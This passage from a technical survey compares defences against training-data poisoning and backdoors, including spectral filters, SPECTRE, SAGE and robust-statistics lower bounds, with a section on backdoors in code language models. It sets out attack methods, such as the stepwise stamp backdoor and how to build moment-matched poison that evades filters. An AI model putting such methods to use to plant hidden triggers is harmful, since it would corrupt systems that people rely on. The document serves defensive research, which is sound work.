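The table shows how many poisoned images Hayase and colleagues removed with and without these steps. In the periodic attack, the trigger is a faint wave pattern across the image.

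| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Whitening with the ordinary covariance | Whitening with the robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Periodic | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Periodic | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |

All three versions run quickly on the same data, so the failures in the middle columns come from weak methods. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine experiments with correctly labelled poison. The 2018 filter removed at most one poisoned image in five of those nine.

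SPECTRE's success depends on how many dimensions it keeps. The features have 4,096 dimensions, but each class has only about 5,000 images. According to Hayase and colleagues, robust covariance estimation needs about d²/ε² samples, which is nearly seven billion at ε = 5%. They therefore keep only the directions in which the data vary most, up to about 100. In the worst case, SPECTRE removed none of the poison with the number fixed at 20, 4% with it fixed at 100, and 87% when it was chosen automatically.

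Even with 50 dimensions, d²/ε² is a million, about 200 times the number of images available. SPECTRE succeeded anyway because the formula allows for the worst possible poison, and these attacks were much easier to detect.

### The 2025 review of defences

Later tests suggest that results on CIFAR-10 do not carry over reliably to other datasets. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and reports more than 3,000 new experiments. Over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST digits, and only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

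One of the datasets was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. After filtering with spectral signatures, the attack success rate, averaged over several attacks and network architectures, was 41% when 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%.

Part of this increase may occur because more poison makes an attack stronger, but the filter's task also changes. Each class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100, so if all the poison has the same label, a poison rate of 0.5% means that a third of the images with that label are poisoned. The share rises to about half at a poison rate of 1% and about five-sixths at 5%. In the 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.5% of the training set added only 5% to the target class.

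Once most images with a given label are poisoned, a filter that uses only their features cannot determine which group is clean, however long it runs. This failure is statistical, and a defender could avoid it by using other information, such as whether the images match their label.

Other failures in the review probably depend on a method's settings. Abad and colleagues used default settings throughout and acknowledge that this probably understated what several defences can do. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, the defence Meta-Sift reduced attack success to about 1% or less, and the models kept an accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, the models it produced classified only about 9% to 13% of clean images correctly.

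They also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence. For more than half of the defences, the attack's success rate varied widely between runs, so a single failed run is weak evidence even about the defence tested.

In some experiments, three defences did not finish within ten hours. That made them impractical there, but it does not demonstrate an information–computation gap, because a faster algorithm might achieve the same result.

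### Cleaning data with 22 verified examples

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give the filter a few examples that an expert has checked. On CIFAR-10, the default set contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together. The poisoned dataset plays no part in this step.
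2. Use this network to compare every image in the poisoned dataset with the 22 verified ones.
3. Estimate the probability that an image is poisoned from a weighted vote of the verified examples, in which the most similar ones count most.
4. Remove the image if this probability is at least 50%.

The first tests used three attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image. Each attack slightly altered 500 of the 50,000 training images without changing their labels. Depending on the attack, SAGE found an average of 480 to 500 altered images and removed 769 to 995 images in total, so 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence.

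A filter can lower the attack success rate while detecting few poisoned images. Against one attack, SAGE and an older defence called EPIC both reduced the rate to 5%. SAGE removed about 900 images, including 480 poisoned ones. EPIC removed about 20,000, including only 60 poisoned ones, whereas removing 20,000 at random would have caught about 200.

Han and colleagues also tested SPECTRE against four newer backdoor attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of one class without changing any labels. The table gives the attack success rates.

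| Attack | No defence | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 76% | 34% |

SPECTRE barely affected Wicked-BadNets, an attack that uses a fixed trigger but carefully selects which images to poison. SAGE did much better and takes only about four minutes to check the dataset. The comparison does not show why SPECTRE failed, because SAGE uses different features and has verified examples. The failure was statistical if no filter could detect the poison without those examples, but SPECTRE was a weak method if a better unsupervised filter could find it. Running SPECTRE on SAGE's features would show how much the features matter.

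Another recent filter, FLARE, reduced the success rates of all four attacks to about 10% or less without using verified examples. But the resulting models were only 46% to 55% accurate, compared with about 95% without a defence, so FLARE did not separate the poison cleanly either.

SAGE's performance also depends on how the verified examples are chosen. When Han and colleagues selected the clean examples without balancing the classes, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, several times as many as before. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this was enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

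Finding even two poisoned examples to verify may be difficult. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. Han and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to SAGE, for instance by making the poisoned images less similar to one another.

### Varied triggers and code models

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that spectral signatures work best when the poisoned examples share a feature direction that clean examples of the same class lack. An attacker can avoid creating a shared direction by using a different trigger for each image. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that many classical filters work against reusable patches but are less effective against triggers that depend on the image.

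Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to language models trained on code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack tested had a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned. This shows that the models learned the backdoors easily, but it doesn't show that the poison was hard to find.

*Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which the filter had a high detection rate for fixed and grammatical triggers in simple code models. For CodeT5, a larger code model, the paper applies the filter to 768 features per example and checks several high-variance directions instead of only the top one. As with SPECTRE, checking only one direction may miss poison that a slightly broader search would find.

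### The missing experiment

None of these experiments plants moment-matched poison in a real dataset and compares fast filters with exhaustive search, so they do not test the gap that the lower bounds predict. Most of the attacks aim to control a model's answers, and their designers did not try to match the moments of the clean features.

Such an experiment would be difficult because exhaustive search is possible only in low dimensions, where the gap is small. In 20 dimensions, a billion random directions almost certainly include one within 25 degrees of the hidden direction, and a computer can check them all. But with three matched moments, the predicted gap is between about 20 and 400 samples, and the constant factors this estimate ignores could easily obscure it. In 1,000 dimensions, the gap is far wider, but no computer could carry out the search.

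With artificial Gaussian data, an experimenter could avoid running an exhaustive search. They know the direction they planted, and theory limits how unusual clean Gaussian data can look along any direction by chance. If the planted direction looks more unusual than that, the search would find it. The distribution of real features is unknown, so the experimenter would need another way to show that no direction in the clean data looks equally unusual. For fourth moments, this is the certification problem, which is hard in general if the small-set expansion hypothesis is true.

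Creating the poison would be difficult too. The attacker chooses images or text, but filters such as SPECTRE examine features that a network learns from the poisoned training set. To match moments, the attacker would have to predict how the poison changes those features.

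## Applying the lower bounds to a data filter

The lower bounds describe what happens as the dimension grows, so what they imply for a particular dataset depends on values such as its dimension and the fraction of poison. The table applies the formulas from earlier sections, ignoring constants, to a hypothetical filter that examines 768 features per example, as in the CodeT5 experiments, when poison makes up 1% of the data. The features are scaled so that clean data have variance of about 1 in every direction.

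| What the defender knows about the clean data | Any algorithm | Known fast algorithms | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with known covariance | Mean error 0.01 | Mean error 0.021 | Add and delete points |
| Gaussian with unknown covariance | 768 samples | 590,000 samples | Add points |
| Bounded fourth moments | Mean error 0.032 | Mean error 0.1 | Add points |

Anyone who can post text on a website that a developer scrapes can add points. Deleting clean points usually requires access to the dataset itself, so the gap in the top row applies to fewer attackers.

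### The factor of 2.1 for the mean

If the attacker can only add points, the factor of 2.1 disappears. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, 2023) gives an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε in almost linear time. It uses about d/ε² samples, which is 7.7 million here.

Even against an attacker who can delete points, the factor matters only for large datasets. The sampling error of an average over n examples is about √(768/n), which is 0.088 for 100,000 examples and falls to 0.021 only when n reaches about 1.7 million.

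The factor also assumes that the clean features are exactly Gaussian. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves that if their tails are only assumed to be as thin as a Gaussian's, no algorithm can guarantee an error below order ε√log(1/ε), even when the attacker only adds points. For example, at ε = 1%, removing the top 1% of a standard Gaussian moves its mean to −0.027, and removing the bottom 1% moves it to +0.027. An attacker can turn either distribution back into the full Gaussian by adding the missing tail, so the defender cannot tell which one was clean. Under this weaker assumption, the larger error is therefore a statistical limit that more computing power would not remove.

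### Checking the figure of 590,000

The figures of 768 and 590,000, which make the sample gap for an unknown covariance look much more serious, don't account for how large an error the attacker hides. Suppose the attacker uses the earlier two-cluster poison, which matches three moments along a secret direction v. With only 1% poison, the clusters must lie far out to hide a large error, so the fourth moment is large and easy to detect.

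The table shows this trade-off. An analyst who trusts the covariance matrix wrongly concludes that the clean variance along v is 1. The fourth column gives the order of magnitude of the sample size that any estimator needs to correct this error, even with clean data. The last column gives the order of magnitude of the sample size at which the spectral method finds v, calculated as d² divided by the square of the excess fourth moment.

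| True clean variance along v | Cluster positions | Fourth moment (Gaussian: 3) | Samples for any algorithm | Samples for the spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±7.0 | 28 | 3,100 | 930 |
| 0.8 | ±4.4 | 7.0 | 19,000 | 36,000 |
| 0.9 | ±3.1 | 4.0 | 77,000 | 580,000 |
| 0.95 | ±2.2 | 3.25 | 310,000 | 9.3 million |

When the hidden error is a factor of two, there is no gap, because the spectral method finds v with fewer samples than an accurate estimate needs anyway. When the attacker hides an error of 10%, the figure of 590,000 is about right, but exhaustive search needs about 77,000 samples instead of 768. The gap is therefore a factor of about eight, though the omitted constants could change it noticeably.

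The theorem behind this gap doesn't prove anything at d = 768. The statistical query bound by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives 2^Ω(d^(c/3)) queries, where c is below 1/6. Here d^(c/3) is less than 1.5, so the number of queries need not be large. The poison used in the proof also has a chi-squared distance of about 10³⁰ at ε = 1%, which makes the bound useless.

The formula for low-degree polynomials is more informative. With a clean variance of 0.9 and 77,000 samples, no polynomial whose terms each involve at most six data points has an advantage above about 0.14. Tests based on these polynomials would therefore have little success at a sample size where exhaustive search might begin to work.

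### Bounded fourth moments

Adding points is also enough to create the gap between errors of 0.1 and 0.032. In the earlier example, poison at distance 7 moved the average by 0.07 without raising the variance above 1. The sampling error falls below 0.1 once there are more than 77,000 examples, and below 0.032 at about 770,000.

A sum-of-squares program can reach the smaller error if the clean data have a short proof that their fourth moments are bounded. But the matrix in such a proof has a row for each product of two features. With 768 features, it has about 295,000 rows and takes about 700 gigabytes to store in double precision. So although the algorithm runs in polynomial time, few defenders could use it as a filter.

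### What the attacker must know and compute

In the Gaussian model, generating poisoned data takes very little computation. The attacker draws 768 Gaussian numbers and rescales them to get a random direction v, then solves the moment equations to place the two clusters. Each poisoned point then takes a few thousand arithmetic operations to generate, while an exhaustive search for v takes time exponential in d.

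The attacker has to know the mean and covariance of the clean data, the poison rate and the features the filter examines. An attacker who only adds points doesn't need to see the defender's dataset, but one who also deletes points has to find those in the tails along v.

The attack also depends on the variance of the clean data. In the covariance example, the clean variance is 0.9 along v and 1 in every other direction, and the poison raises the variance along v to exactly 1. A real attacker cannot change the clean variance by adding points. If it were 1 in every direction, the same attack would raise the variance along v to 1.11, and with enough data v would be the top eigenvector. The attacker could look for a direction in which the clean data vary less, or rely on the features' variances differing so much that an 11% rise does not stand out.

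Learned features make this harder. When the clean data are Gaussian, the attacker can fill the other 767 directions with Gaussian noise. If the clean features are not Gaussian, that noise could reveal the poison. The attacker could instead copy the features of a real example and change only the component along v, but features often depend on one another, so changing one component could produce a combination that never occurs in clean data.

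There may also be no image or piece of text with the required features. And if the developer trains the network on the poisoned data, the features change (see the previous section). The lower bounds assume that the attacker can choose the feature vectors directly, so they don't show that such an attack is possible with real inputs.

### Undetected poison and the damage it does

A defender who only wants an accurate mean doesn't have to find the poison. In the earlier example, a filter that stopped with a top variance of 1.05 guaranteed an error of at most 0.064 in any direction. This is small compared with the distance from a typical data point to the mean, which is about 28 with 768 features. The guarantee holds however well the attacker has hidden the remaining poison.

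The guarantee does not limit the effect of a backdoor, because it concerns an average over clean data, while a backdoor acts on inputs with a trigger, which clean data may never contain. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that a backdoor can work even if the poison is a vanishing fraction of the training set.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose clean inputs all lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the feature space. The attack works as follows:

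1. Choose a fixed change to the input, called a stamp, that is perpendicular to this subspace. It doesn't affect the correct label.
2. Take random examples from one class, add the stamp, and give them the label of the other class.
3. Add these examples to the training set. The clean data place no constraint on the classifier's weights in the direction of the stamp, so a learner that minimises training errors can fit the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly.
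4. Add the stamp to new inputs from the first class. The classifier now mislabels most of them.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the classifier's complexity and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. A 90% success rate against a linear classifier with 768 features takes about 7,700 poisoned examples, ignoring constants and a term for the chance of failure. That is less than 0.01% of a dataset with 100 million examples. A stamp of length 1 on those examples moves the dataset's average by less than 0.0001.

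The attacker may not need to know which subspace the clean data lie in. Manoj and Blum show that a random stamp works if the number of features is at least of order s log(s/δ)/γ², where s is the dimension of the subspace, γ is the distance between the clean data and the decision boundary, and δ is the chance of failure. For s = 20, γ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, this expression is about 480, so 768 features are enough if the constant in the bound is close to 1.

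This attack needs much less knowledge than matching moments does, but it's easier to detect. Clean data don't vary in the direction of the stamp, so a filter that looks for directions with unusually little clean variance could find the poison. Manoj and Blum show that if the stamp is shorter than γ, the learner can also detect the attack by requiring a large margin between the classes, because no classifier with such a margin fits all the training data.

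The memorization capacity, which measures the room for such attacks, is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, outside the clean data, to which a classifier can give arbitrary labels without changing its answers on clean data. When the sets are those that the allowed stamps can produce, a backdoor of this kind exists if the capacity is at least 1 and is impossible if it is 0. Linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s when the clean data fill only s of the d dimensions. For halfspaces, the capacity is 0 if the clean data cover a convex region and the attacker's inputs must stay inside it. By contrast, the hidden-direction attacks on the mean work even when the clean data spread out in every direction.

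### What more data would change

Collecting more data defeats poison that matches a fixed number of moments. In the example with a clean variance of 0.9, the spectral method needs about 580,000 examples, and its main calculation takes a few hundred billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do easily. An attacker could respond by hiding a smaller error. Once the attacker has to match four moments using only added points, the error hidden in the variance is at most about 4.4%.

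If the attacker can also delete points, the higher-moment filter needs d^O(√log(1/ε)) samples to reduce the mean error to order ε. At ε = 1%, √log(1/ε) is about 2.1. The constant in the exponent is unknown. If it were 1, the filter would need about 1.6 million samples, and if it were 2, more than two trillion.

Under bounded fourth moments, the gap remains however much data the defender has, because finding the bad direction stays hard. Adding clean data would not stop Manoj and Blum's backdoor either.

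### Knowing the covariance

In the covariance example, a defender who knows the clean covariance can rescale the features so that clean data should have variance 1 in every direction. The poison then raises the variance along v to 1.11, which the ordinary spectral filter can detect with about 62,000 samples. For bounded fourth moments, knowing the covariance exactly lets a fast algorithm reduce the error from 0.1 to 0.032, as described earlier.

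Even the mean of a Gaussian is harder to estimate when the covariance is unknown. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) reports that, in this case, the fastest known algorithm with error of order ε takes quasi-polynomial time, even when the attacker can only add points.

A defender could estimate the covariance from data collected before the attack. To detect a 10% change in any direction, they would need about 77,000 clean examples, and the new data would have to come from the same distribution. If retraining changes the features, the old covariance no longer applies.

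### A few trusted examples

A few verified clean examples are not enough to detect a small shift in the mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) show that it takes about √d/r² clean samples to tell whether the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian is 0 or at least r away from 0. With 22 examples, the number of verified images in SAGE, the smallest detectable shift is about 1.1. Detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 2,800 examples, and a shift of 0.02 takes about 69,000.

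The trusted set must also be very clean. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if an attacker may have corrupted a fraction r/100 of the set, the number of samples any test needs grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

Verified poisoned examples are far more useful, as the earlier calculation with 1,000 labelled points showed. In the example with a clean variance of 0.9, the poisoned points have variance 10.9 along v. Even 100 of them typically give a direction whose overlap with v is about 0.7. The defender can then test the full dataset along that single direction.

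### Data in batches by source

Knowing where each data point came from can provide much the same information. Suppose one source supplies 100 points, all poisoned as in the earlier example. The top eigenvalue of that batch's sample covariance is about 19, compared with about 14 for a clean batch of the same size. Random variation is small enough to tell the two apart, so the filter can check each source separately and flag the bad one.

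The attacker can avoid this by spreading the poison over many sources. If every batch of 100 contains only one poisoned point, grouping the data by source gives the defender no new information. How much grouping helps depends on how hard it is for the attacker to control or imitate many independent sources.

### When there is no statistical signal

All of these remedies assume that the poison differs from clean data in some way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this assumption may fail for backdoor triggers. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the correct label, "cat", unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other images containing a hat as cats. A clean dataset could plausibly include cats wearing hats, so without further assumptions nothing identifies these images as poison.

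In the second example, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged. Images labelled "tennis ball" in ImageNet already teach models to rely so heavily on the ball that adding one to another picture can change the model's prediction. The training set is the same whether or not someone plans to exploit this, so no filter can detect the plan from the data, even with unlimited computing power.

These failures are statistical, which is why a filter needs an assumption about clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues find such assumptions in every defence they examine. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's features, others that the trigger is small, and others that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

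They propose assuming the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much adding one more training example with that feature improves the model's performance on such examples. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, so they see no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10, and estimated how each training image affected every prediction. The defence then looks for a group of images that strongly improve the model's performance on one another. Finding the best group is NP-hard in general, and a commercial solver took several days on one instance even after they simplified the problem, so they ran a fast local search from many random starting points and removed the images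 that appeared most often in its results.

In eight experiments, networks trained on the poisoned data correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After filtering, this rose to between 83% and 85%, almost the same as on clean images. In the six experiments with reported results for SPECTRE, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 20% and 81%. The local search is not guaranteed to find the best group, but it was good enough for these attacks.

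The assumption can fail when too much of the data is poisoned. In one experiment with 5% poison, the model learned the trigger so well from half of the data that another poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead solved the problem.

### Filtering and robust generalisation

Manoj and Blum show that, in their setting, training a classifier to ignore triggers is essentially the same problem as filtering the data. They assume that the learner knows which changes an attacker might use as triggers, and that none of these changes affects the correct label. A classifier generalises robustly if it labels nearly all new inputs correctly whichever of these triggers the attacker adds.

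The filter doesn't have to remove every poisoned example. It has to leave a training set on which minimising the number of errors under the worst allowed stamp gives a robust classifier. Manoj and Blum prove both directions:

- Suppose poison makes up at most a third of the data. If an algorithm can find a subset that keeps nearly all the clean examples and that some classifier fits well under every allowed stamp, the learner can use it to train a robust classifier.
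- Suppose poison makes up at most a fraction α of the data, where α is at most 1/6. If an algorithm can learn a robust classifier with up to 2α poison, the defender can use it to build a filter.

The second result makes sense because a robust classifier correctly labels a stamped spam email as "spam". The attacker has labelled it "not spam", so the disagreement points to the poisoned example.

These results concern the amount of data, but they also apply to running time if the learner can efficiently minimise errors under the worst allowed stamp. This is possible for linear classifiers when the stamps form a bounded, symmetric convex set. In that case, if no fast filter existed, no fast algorithm could learn a robust classifier either.

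Manoj and Blum do not show that backdoor filtering is computationally hard for any particular problem. They leave open which problems have both an efficient filter and an efficient way to train against the worst stamp.
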